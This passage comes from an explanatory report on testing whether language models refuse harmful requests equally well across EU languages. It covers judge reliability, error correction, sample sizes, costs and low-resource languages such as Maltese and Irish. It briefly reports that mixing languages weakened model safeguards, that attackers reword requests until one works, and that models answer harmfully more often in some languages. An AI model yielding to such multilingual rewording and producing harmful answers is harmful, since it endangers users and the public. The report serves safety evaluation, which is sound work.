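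Every answer in the study was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have approved them all. When nearly all labels are the same, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Those two figures imply that its labels for the same answer in two languages matched about 96% of the time. The study shows that a judge's few errors tend to fall on different items in different languages, not that judges contradict themselves on most answers. It did not test safety labels.

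In work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested safety labels (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). Six LLM judges assessed the same answers in English and in translations into five languages, including French. One group of prompts concerned violence, crime and self-harm, and the other regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score.

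On the first group, the judges agreed fairly well about safety, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.60 in English and 0.61 in French. On the second group, alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, no better than chance, even though raw agreement was 74 to 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, never changed its safety label for them.

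The kind of harm affected these judges' reliability far more than whether the language was English or French. This is a problem for any test of harm avoidance, because the judges are most reliable on blatant requests and outright refusals, and much less reliable on answers like the advice to the Lithuanian parent about paracetamol.

### Newer judges and EU languages

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) used GPT-5 mini to score customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote the dialogues to the same specifications in each language. The judge ranked the models similarly across languages on grammar and fluency, but the researchers report that its coherence rankings were almost uncorrelated between languages.

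That last result is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the average coherence scores put the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages. The order did change considerably on another task, in which the judge had to work out from a dialogue what specifications the writer had received. In two side checks, translating the judge's instructions into Estonian barely changed the scores, and switching between six judges in Finnish, including GPT-5.1, had similarly little effect.

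Scoring the same answers with a second judge is also an easy way to test whether a language gap is real. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the same answers from Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o labelled 9 answers unsafe in English and 52 in Italian, out of about 315 in each language. Claude labelled 8 and 56 unsafe. The gap appears with either judge, but two judges can make the same mistake, such as marking an unsafe answer as safe because it opens with a warning.

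Researchers often use AI judges without comparing their scores with people's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention AI judges. Only 33 used one as an evaluator in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and eight of those never checked it against anything. The review classified four of the 33 as dealing with safety or toxicity, and three of those four had no check.

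Even when developers check an AI judge, they may not check it in every language it scores. The review describes a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese whose developers compared it with human ratings only in English, where a judge is least likely to fail. It recommends checking the judge in every target language, keeping people involved, and documenting who the annotators are.

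### Guard models as scorers

Many safety tests, including M-ALERT and RefusEU, use guard models as judges. Guards are cheaper to run than a large general model, but their quality varies a lot. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared several guards on a multilingual test using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When judging answers, Llama Guard 3 averaged about 61 out of 100 and the newer Llama Guard 4 about 58, while PolyGuard, which had multilingual training, scored 80. In the same study, a guard trained only in English averaged 64 overall, while one built on the same underlying model with multilingual data averaged 82.

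An AI judge may not need training in every language. *CREST* (2025) reports that its larger guard model beat most rivals in French, Italian and Portuguese without training on any of them. But these are widely spoken languages related to Spanish or English, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work in Estonian.

PolyGuardPrompts, a common multilingual test for guards, covers ten official EU languages: Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. It omits the other 14, including Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Greek, Hungarian and Romanian. Testers should also check what a guard was designed to label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that classifies users' requests, so good results on PolyGuardPrompts do not show that this guard can score a model's answers.

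Correcting a harmful-answer rate for the judge's errors requires separate figures for missed harm and false alarms, which an F1 score combines into one number.

### How a judge can create a gap

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts in both Danish and Latvian. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% in Danish, but only 80% and 97% in Latvian. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers in each language. All the numbers are invented.

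| | Danish | Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 190 | 160 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 98 | 294 |
| All flagged answers | 288 | 454 |
| Observed rate | 2.88% | 4.54% |

The judge flags about 2.9% of answers as harmful in Danish and 4.5% in Latvian, a gap of 1.66 points, even though the true rates are the same. The judge's errors alone would use up most of a two-point non-inferiority margin. The model looks less safe in Latvian, even though the judge misses more harm there, because almost two thirds of the Latvian flags are false alarms.

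The observed rate is the sum of the harmful answers that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

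For Danish, this is 0.0188 ÷ 0.94, and for Latvian 0.0154 ÷ 0.77. Both equal 0.02, and the gap disappears.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of a judge's error depends on the true rate. The Latvian judge in this example overstates the share of harmful answers when the true share is below 13% and understates it above that. If 30% of answers were harmful, it would report about 26%. Uncorrected results can therefore make safe models look more harmful than they are and dangerous models look less harmful.

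In the 24-language study, GPT-4o's fitted rate of harmful answers rose from 3.6% in English to 13% in Maltese. For such errors to explain the whole increase, the judge would have had to wrongly flag about 10% of the harmless Maltese answers. That is unlikely, because the same judge found few harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any language. It is still possible, though, because Claude refused far more often and refusals are easier to label than helpful answers.

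### Correcting the rate with human labels

Nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity in Latvian in advance. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The tester calculates the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged and the share of harmless ones that it passed, then puts both into the formula. The confidence interval has to reflect the uncertainty in both the calibration sample and the main test.

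When harm is rare, specificity matters most. In the Latvian example, an error of one percentage point in the estimated specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, whereas the same error in sensitivity shifts it by less than 0.03. If speakers label 300 Latvian answers as harmless and the judge flags nine of them, the best estimate of specificity is 97%, but anything from about 94.4% to 98.4% is plausible. The corrected rate would be 3.8% at the top of that range and below zero at the bottom.

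The formula can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The number of labels a safety test needs, and their cost, depend on the margin the provider has chosen.

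The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, which approaches zero as the judge's scoring approaches random guessing, so small errors in the numerator cause large errors in the result. If the judge is that weak in a language, it is better to have people label the test answers, provided the provider can find enough qualified speakers, which may be difficult for Maltese and Irish.

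Reusing one calibration sample for several models is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on all their answers. A new model that more often puts a warning before harmful content could lower the judge's sensitivity without any change to the judge. The provider should therefore label some fresh answers from each new model.

The sample also has to include answers that the judge passed. If people check only the answers it flagged, they will find its false alarms but never the harm it missed, which was the main problem in Japanese. If the tester deliberately samples flagged answers at a higher rate than passed ones, the calculation must give each flagged answer less weight. Annotators should work without seeing the judge's labels. At least two should label each answer, because the formula treats the human label as correct and cannot adjust for an annotator's mistakes.

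English also needs its own calibration sample. Each language gap is the difference between that language's corrected rate and the corrected English rate, so an error in the English rate would shift the gap for all 23 other languages.

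## How many test prompts are needed, and what do they cost?

A provider needs roughly 1,560 harmful prompts per language to show that a model is as safe in the other 23 languages as in English. This assumes a harmful-answer rate of 2% and a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points. The full test would cost about $50,000 to $870,000, depending mainly on how much time people spend on the prompts and answers. Fees for running the model are a small part of this.

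### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to n harmful prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n.

| Prompts with no harmful answer | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
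| 299 | 1% |
| 1,400 | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Finding no harmful answers in 100 prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a model that answers harmfully 1% of the time would still get this result 37% of the time. The RefusEU test set has 1,400 prompts per language, which can provide much stronger evidence. If the model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.2%. Two harmful answers would raise that limit to about 0.45%.

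*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this reasoning to eight widely used safety tests. Seven were large enough to show a failure rate below 1%, but none could show a rate below 0.1%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take almost 30,000 prompts without a failure. Kaur argues that for the rarest and most catastrophic harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

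Low rates still matter when a model has many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that harmful answers too rare to appear in a normal test can still occur at the scale of real use. If people in the EU sent a model a million harmful requests a month, a rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 harmful answers a month.

The 3/n limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two English safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A determined attacker's prompts are even less like a random sample, because the attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. Finding no failures in 1,400 plain Slovak requests therefore puts no limit on how often a skilled attacker would succeed in that language.

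### How a non-inferiority test works

A clean result can support an absolute floor, but a claim of parity requires a comparison with English. Finding no significant difference in that comparison does not show that the languages are equally safe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too small to find one.

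A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the other language is worse than English by at least the margin, and the provider has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption:

1. Choose the margin before seeing any results.
2. Measure the harmful-answer rate in both languages and calculate the gap.
3. Calculate the upper confidence limit for the gap, which is the largest gap that the data leave plausible.
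4. Pass the language only if this limit is below the margin.

The required number of prompts per language comes from a formula that Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use for clinical trials:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (M − G)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in English and the other language, G is the true gap between them, and M is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a language whose gap equals the margin. For a 5% risk it is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which here is the chance that a language with no gap will pass. For 90% power it is 1.282.

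If the true rate of harmful answers is 2% in both languages and the margin is two percentage points, the test needs about 840 prompts per language (8.56 × 0.0392 ÷ 0.0004). If the model then gives 17 harmful answers in English and 23 in Latvian, the measured gap is 0.7 points and its upper limit is 1.94 points, so the model passes in Latvian. With 24 harmful answers in Latvian, the upper limit would be 2.07 points and the model would fail.

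The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true rate were 3% in Latvian and 2% in English, the gap would still be within the margin, but the provider would need about 4,170 prompts per language to have a 90% chance of showing that. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a stricter error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the number in the original example to about 1,030.

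The margin needs its own justification. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points in either direction, and 12 models passed. A more sensitive test still found differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages for four of those models. That may be acceptable for puzzles, but in a safety test with a ten-point margin, a model could pass while giving harmful answers to 2% of prompts in English and 11% in Latvian.

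A careless test is also more dangerous when the aim is to show that languages behave alike than when it is to find differences. EMA warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so a false pass becomes more likely. In a language test, garbled prompts or a judge that misses harm could have this effect.

One safeguard is to run the same test on a model that is known to be unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested such a model, a Llama 8B with its refusals removed. It gave harmful answers to 75% of their English prompts but only 26% of their German ones. The German prompts may be milder, the guard models may miss more harm in German, or the removal may have worked less well there. Until the cause is known, a pass in German on this test is weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

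### When all 23 languages must pass

A provider that claims parity only when all 23 languages pass does not need the correction for false positives that testing many hypotheses usually requires. The claim can be wrong only if a language with a gap as large as the margin passes anyway, and any such language has at most a 5% chance of passing. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, applies the same rule to drugs that must succeed on several measures.

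This rule lowers power. With 840 prompts per language, a model that is equally safe in every language has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing all 23 would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. The FDA rejects accepting a higher error rate in each test to make up for this, so the provider needs more prompts. For an 80% chance of passing all 23, each test needs about 99% power, which takes about 1,560 prompts per language.

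The 23 tests are not independent, because they all use the same English results. If the model does unusually well on the English prompts, every other language looks worse. Allowing for this, the chance that all 23 pass is about 46% rather than 9%. About 1,300 prompts per language would then be enough to raise that chance to 80%, so the figure of 1,560 is cautious.

| True rate in every language | Margin | Prompts per language, 90% chance that one language passes | Prompts per language, 80% chance that all 23 pass |
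|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 840 | 1,560 |
| 2% | 1 point | 3,360 | 6,220 |
| 5% | 2 points | 2,030 | 3,770 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 3,410 | 6,320 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The last row matters for the strongest models, whose rates may already be well below 1%. They would easily meet a two-point margin, but it would allow a rate of 2.4% in Maltese when the English rate was 0.5%.

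Testing against an absolute floor takes fewer prompts because it doesn't require a comparison with English. If the floor is 5% and the true rate is 2% in every language, about 600 prompts per language give an 80% chance that all 24 languages pass.

### Searching for a failing language

A regulator may instead want to find any language in which the model is less safe. It then needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because a single false positive is enough to produce a wrong accusation. Even if the model is equally safe in every language, 23 independent tests with a 5% false positive rate each have a 69% chance of producing at least one false positive.

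The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by 23, which gives about 0.2% for each test. Detecting a rise from 2% in English to 4% in another language with 90% power would take about 1,240 prompts per language without the correction and 2,480 with it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), however, calls a correction for multiple testing counterproductive when many tests serve only to flag possible risks. A regulator could likewise screen all 24 languages without a correction, then retest any suspicious ones with new prompts before accusing the provider.

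### Matched prompts, repeated runs and harm categories

The formula above treats the English and Latvian prompts as unrelated samples. If they are translations of each other, only the prompts with different labels in the two languages add uncertainty to the gap. If the failure rate is 2% in both languages and half of the failures occur on the same prompts, the number of prompts needed falls from 840 to about 430.

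Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found savings of about this size when comparing models on the same maths and coding questions. Matching may save much less in safety tests across several languages. On M-ALERT, QwQ 32B mostly failed on different prompts in different languages, and matching hardly helps when failures do not overlap. A provider should therefore estimate the overlap in a pilot before reducing the number of prompts.

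A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and repeated runs address this source of uncertainty. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each of 876 harmful English prompts 20 times on four small open models, under different random settings. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced responses with more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the usual label 92.5% of the time.

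Running each prompt several times helps, but five answers to one prompt are worth less than answers to five prompts. Kaur gives the standard adjustment:

Effective sample size = number of answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With five answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, 504 prompts produce 2,520 answers, which give as much information as 840 unrelated ones. Repeating prompts is worthwhile in a language where they are expensive to write, since extra answers cost very little.

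The report must say whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which tested 328 prompts five times each and found a problem with four prompts. That suggests about 1.2% of prompts are a problem, but Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

The same adjustment applies to prompts that are variations of one another. If the 1,400 RefusEU prompts formed groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 740 independent prompts, and a clean result would show a rate below 0.4% instead of 0.2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by treating all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

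Making separate claims for each type of harm adds the most to the cost. RefusEU has 14 harm categories with 100 prompts in each, so even zero failures in a category would show only that its failure rate is below 3%. To show parity in all 14 categories and 23 languages, the model would have to pass 322 tests. An 80% chance of passing them all would require about 2,300 prompts per category, or 32,200 per language. It is more realistic to test parity on the overall rate and use the categories to flag problems for a closer look.

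### A cost model

Kanepajs and colleagues paid $134.54 in fees to test five models in 24 languages with 200 prompts per language, or about 0.56 cents per answer. They put the cost of the whole project, including checks of their assumptions, at under $200. The cost was low because they relied on machine translation and an AI judge, with very little human checking.

A test that could support a claim of parity needs more prompts. The estimate below assumes 1,560 harmful prompts per language, plus 600 harmless ones to measure over-refusal. The 600 would be enough for a five-point margin if the AI model refused 5% of harmless requests. The total is 2,160 prompts per language, or 51,840 across the 24 languages.

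The low estimate assumes a public English test set, machine-translated and quickly checked by a speaker of each language. One person labels each answer to a harmful prompt, and the AI judge labels the answers to harmless prompts. The high estimate adds 600 native prompts per language to test an absolute floor. It also assumes that every prompt is run five times and that two people label one of the answers to each harmful prompt.

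| Item | Low estimate | Cost | High estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers and AI labels | 51,840 at 0.56 cents | $290 | 331,200 at 9 cents | $29,800 |
| Checking translations | 49,680 prompts, 1 minute each at $30 an hour | $24,800 | 49,680 prompts, 5 minutes each at $60 an hour | $248,400 |
| Writing native prompts | None | $0 | 14,400 prompts, 20 minutes each at $60 an hour | $288,000 |
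| Human labels | 37,440 labels, 1 minute each at $30 an hour | $18,700 | 103,680 labels, 2 minutes each at $60 an hour | $207,400 |
| Expert review of difficult answers | 480 answers, 10 minutes each at $75 an hour | $6,000 | 2,592 answers, 15 minutes each at $150 an hour | $97,200 |
| Total | | About $50,000 | | About $870,000 |

The wages and times are assumptions, not market prices, and a provider should replace them with its own quotes. The low estimate uses the average fee per answer from 2024. The 9 cents in the high estimate are 4 cents for an AI label plus an assumed 5 cents for an answer, which allows for models that write out long reasoning first. The 4 cents come from *JudgeLM* (2023), where 100,000 labels from GPT-4 cost about $4,000.

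Fees also depend on the language. Providers charge by the token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Kanepajs and colleagues note that languages with little data often need more tokens per word, so the same answer can cost more in Maltese than in English. Their average fee covers all 24 languages, so it already includes this effect. Even if every language except English needed twice as many tokens as assumed, the high total would rise by only about 3%.

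Some languages need more tokens than others to say the same thing, which can affect the results as well as the cost. If the tester sets the same token limit for every answer, answers in those languages will be cut off earlier, perhaps before the harmful part. The limit should be high enough for answers to end naturally in every language.

### Who can afford it?

For the largest developers, these sums are small. Kanepajs and colleagues cite training costs of more than $100 million for a frontier model in 2024 and a projected $1 billion by 2027. The high estimate for testing is less than 1% of $100 million, and the low estimate is 0.05%. Cost alone is therefore a poor reason for these developers to test only in English, though the law may not require them to test in all 24 languages.

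The low estimate is 5% of a $1 million annual budget, and the high estimate is 87%. A company with a budget that size often builds on another provider's model, but it can't rely on that provider's test results alone, because its own fine-tuning may weaken safety in some languages.

Sharing the prompts would reduce costs. They account for about half of the low total and more than 60% of the high one, and testers can reuse them as long as developers do not train on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test sets for this purpose. A small provider that used a shared set would pay only for answers, labels and expert review, which cost about $25,000 in the low estimate.

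### Ways to save

Using a larger set of English prompts would reduce the total number of harmful prompts from 37,440 to about 26,100. English appears in all 23 comparisons, so extra English prompts improve every one, and they need no translation. With about 4,670 prompts in English and 930 in each other language, the provider would still have at least an 80% chance of passing all 23 comparisons. This assumes the extra English prompts are no easier or harder than the rest.

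A provider could test in two stages, first putting 200 harmful prompts to the model in every language, then running the full test only in languages where it gives eight or more harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers in a language is 8%, the first stage would flag that language about 99% of the time, but if the rate is 4%, it would miss the language about 45% of the time. This approach assumes that only severe failures matter at the first stage, and passing it does not show that the model is as safe in that language as in English.

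Another way to tier the languages is to test them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. For ranked outcomes in drug trials, EMEA accepts this without a correction for multiple testing, provided the company sets the order in advance and makes no claims about any outcome after the failure. But if a provider ranked languages by number of speakers, a failure in Danish would prevent it from claiming anything about Maltese.

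Testing one language from each family would be cheaper still. This assumes that related languages behave alike, which the RefusEU results for Latvian and Lithuanian contradict.

In **adaptive item selection**, software chooses each new prompt based on the model's earlier answers and skips those that are almost certain to get a refusal. This can give a precise result with fewer prompts, but it requires knowing how difficult each prompt is in each language, and a mistranslation can change that difficulty without anyone noticing. The 3/n limit and the parity formula also no longer apply directly, because the prompts are not a random sample.

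Human experts can adapt too, and Kaur warns against counting each of their attempts as a separate test. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. That trial can still be valuable. If the expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, failing in a single trial cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one-ninth of what they were. To use this argument for Estonian, a provider would need evidence of how often the expert succeeds in Estonian against models known to be safe and models known to be unsafe.

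**Correcting AI labels with human labels.** *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels, much as Lee and colleagues do. It also makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in the correction. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that both sets cover random samples of the same kind of answers.

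One of their examples combines 100 human labels with 10,000 AI labels, but it tests whether a failure rate is below 25%. At a harmful-answer rate of 2%, 100 human labels would include only about two harmful answers, far too few to estimate how often the judge misses them.

The method saves money only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful and AI labels are free and unlimited. With a judge that catches 95% of harmful answers and passes 99% of harmless ones, the provider would need about 40% fewer human labels than if people labelled a random sample without a judge. With a judge that catches 80% and passes 97%, it would need 2.7 times as many as without a judge. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test beats human labels alone, so a provider can check after a pilot whether each language meets them. The savings are likely to be smallest in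 the languages where the judge is least accurate.

Adding AI labels also cannot remove errors from the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in tests that included safety labels. The problem gets worse as the sample grows, because the reported uncertainty shrinks while the judge's error stays the same. Messing recommends a small pilot with several judges and versions of the instructions, which can show whether extra money is better spent on more prompts or on a second judge.

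## What can be tested in the smallest languages, such as Maltese and Irish?

A provider can test refusals in Maltese and Irish with the same methods as in French, but it would have to prepare most of the material itself. Most public tests in the two languages measure how well a model uses the language, and very few measure safety. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model that replies with nonsense gives no harmful answers and can look safe.

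### Which languages are missing

Irish and Maltese have far less web text than any other official EU language. *UCCIX* (2024), which adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Irish, pooled five collections of Irish text and had 1.8 billion characters left after cleaning, or roughly 300 million words. The largest models are trained on trillions of words.

The lack of text helps to explain why many tests omit Irish and Maltese, but not why they omit other languages. RefusEU leaves out 12 official languages: Bulgarian, Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Maltese, Romanian and Swedish. Ten of them have more web text than Latvian, which RefusEU includes, and Dutch has slightly more than Polish. Krasnodębska and colleagues list the missing languages as a limitation and recommend adding more languages.

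OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard* covers 21 languages and lacks only Irish, Maltese and Croatian, although Croatian has more web text than Slovenian or any of the Baltic languages. The EU20 tests, which were translated with DeepL, omit the same three languages. The choice of languages may therefore have depended more on the translation software available at the time than on the size of each language.

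| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Harmful answers on RefusEU, Llama 8B | Harmful answers on RefusEU, Llama 70B | On the OpenGPT-X leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 0.21% | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Slovenian | 0.16% | 33.65% | 7.43% | Yes |
| Lithuanian | 0.16% | 15.40% | 4.93% | Yes |
| Estonian | 0.13% | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Latvian | 0.09% | 34.55% | 5.64% | Yes |
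| Irish | 0.007% | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Maltese | 0.004% | Not covered | Not covered | No |

PolyGuardPrompts, the common test for guard models, covers none of these seven languages, so a provider has little evidence of how well a guard would score answers in them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that AI judges are especially tempting where expert annotators are scarce, but may also be least reliable there.

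### Tests in Irish

*Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests Irish grammar. Three fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs of sentences, each with one correct sentence and one containing a single error. For example, "Labhróidh Liam amárach" ("Liam will speak tomorrow") is correct, but "Liam labhróidh amárach" is not, because the verb comes first in Irish. Native speakers chose the correct sentence 90.1% of the time, and GPT-5 73.5% of the time. The open-weight models averaged 50.7%, about the same as guessing. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum or turned it off, so these scores may understate what the models can do in normal use.

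A model can understand a request without perfect grammar, so exam questions are a better guide to comprehension than grammar tests. *IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 850 questions in each language, across 12 subjects, from Ireland's 2024 school-leaving exam, which has identical papers in Irish and English. The best model answered 76.2% correctly in English and 55.8% in Irish, although students do equally well in both languages. The models gave valid Irish answers less than 80% of the time.

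These results are from older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In June 2026, Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking regions, launched a public leaderboard and announced that models now perform comparably to humans on Irish-language tasks. Its *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) ranks Gemini 3 Flash first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 had dropped from second to sixth within a month as newer models were added.

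A newer or larger model is not always better in Irish. At the launch, Údarás na Gaeltachta reported that Claude 3.7 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 on many Irish tasks. A provider therefore needs to test each new version in Irish, even if it has improved in English.

University College Cork lists five benchmarks behind the leaderboard, including a safety dataset called IrishMultiJail. The name suggests an Irish version of MultiJail, the set of 315 harmful requests. However, the agency's two announcements give no harmful-answer rates, and the first describes safety as a priority for future work.

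### Tests in Maltese

*MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open models on 11 tasks in Maltese, none of which measures safety. The tasks include sorting news by topic, answering questions about a text, translating and summarising.

Many models scored close to zero on tasks that required writing Maltese, but did better when they only had to choose a label. Whether a model had been trained on Maltese mattered more than its size or the number of languages it covered. Models generally did worse with instructions in Maltese than in English, even if they had been trained on Maltese. A test with English instructions may therefore overstate how well a model serves someone who writes only in Maltese.

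None of the 55 models has more than 15 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models. One of those, GPT-5.4, did about as well in Maltese as in English in the dialogue games.

### What is known about refusals

At least two studies have tested refusals in both Maltese and Irish. Kanepajs and colleagues ran one in 2024, but did not report having a speaker of either language check the translations.

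Neuwinger and colleagues included Irish and Maltese in their 2026 test. Even before the researchers applied their safety training, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers much less often in these two languages than in the average non-English language. After the training, its rate of harmful answers was slightly lower in Irish (0.6%) than in German (1.0%).

A small model is unlikely to be safer in Irish than in German. If it appears safer in tests, it may have misunderstood some of the Irish prompts or been unable to write a useful answer.

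### When a useless answer counts as safe

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies. They cite evidence that models become less safe in languages with less data, but also follow instructions less reliably. The two problems have opposite effects on the harmful-answer rate:

Harmful-answer rate = share of answers that are intelligible × share of intelligible answers that are harmful

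The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 harmful requests in each column.

| | English | Maltese, old model | Maltese, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintelligible answers | 0 | 400 | 20 |
| Clear refusals | 960 | 570 | 931 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 30 | 49 |
| Harmful-answer rate | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Harmful share of intelligible answers | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The old model looks safer in Maltese than in English only because 40% of its Maltese answers are useless. The new model writes much better Maltese and, when its answers make sense, refuses at least as reliably as the old one. But its harmful-answer rate is 4.9%, up from 3.0% for the old model. If a provider reported only this rate, improving the model's Maltese would seem to have made it less safe.

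Leaving out the unintelligible answers only partly solves the problem. A refusal can be one stock sentence, which even a weak model can learn, while a harmful answer usually needs several correct sentences. Many of the 400 unintelligible answers could therefore be failed attempts to comply. If all of them were, the old model would have tried to help with 43% of the requests. A speaker of the language should read a sample of these answers and record whether the model seemed to be refusing or complying.

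*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, uses an AI judge to rate separately whether an answer is meaningful and whether it is safe. On the scale for meaning, a clear refusal can get the top score of 7, while an incomprehensible answer gets 1. The project's guidelines recommend the "unsafe" label when in doubt. If a tester applied that rule to garbled answers, a weak model could look more dangerous than it is.

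The meaning scale also gives 1 to an answer that is mostly in the wrong language. For Maltese and Irish, this score should not affect the safety label, because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland and most users could follow a harmful answer in it. Maltese speakers often mix English into their sentences, and Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixing languages weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a Maltese test should include some ordinary mixed-language requests as well as prompts in standard Maltese.

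The provider could also check comprehension separately by asking the model to explain harmless sentences that contain the key words from the harmful prompts. If the model can't explain them, a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that its refusals work.

### Can a related language stand in?

A provider could use Slovenian results for Croatian if results from a related language were a good substitute. RefusEU has no Croatian prompts, but it includes three pairs of closely related languages to test this on. The last column below shows results for the 70B model after other developers removed its refusals and the researchers retrained it in English only.

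| Languages | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 70B, retrained in English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish / Portuguese | 2.90% / 3.55% | 1.00% / 1.79% | 0.21% / 1.36% |
| Czech / Slovak | 12.95% / 12.15% | 2.79% / 2.43% | 3.19% / 13.54% |
| Lithuanian / Latvian | 15.40% / 34.55% | 4.93% / 5.64% | 8.21% / 7.50% |

Spanish and Portuguese have similar rates for all three models, but the other pairs do not. A provider that used Lithuanian results for Latvian would have underestimated the 8B model's rate by 19 points. Czech results predicted Slovak results well for the ordinary 70B model, but not for the retrained one. Both models received the same prompts, so differences between the Czech and Slovak prompts cannot explain the change. A related language that is a good substitute for one version of a model may therefore be unsuitable for the next.

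Errors of this size are far larger than a two-point non-inferiority margin. Results in a related language can help a provider decide which languages to test first, but they cannot show that a model is safe in an untested one.

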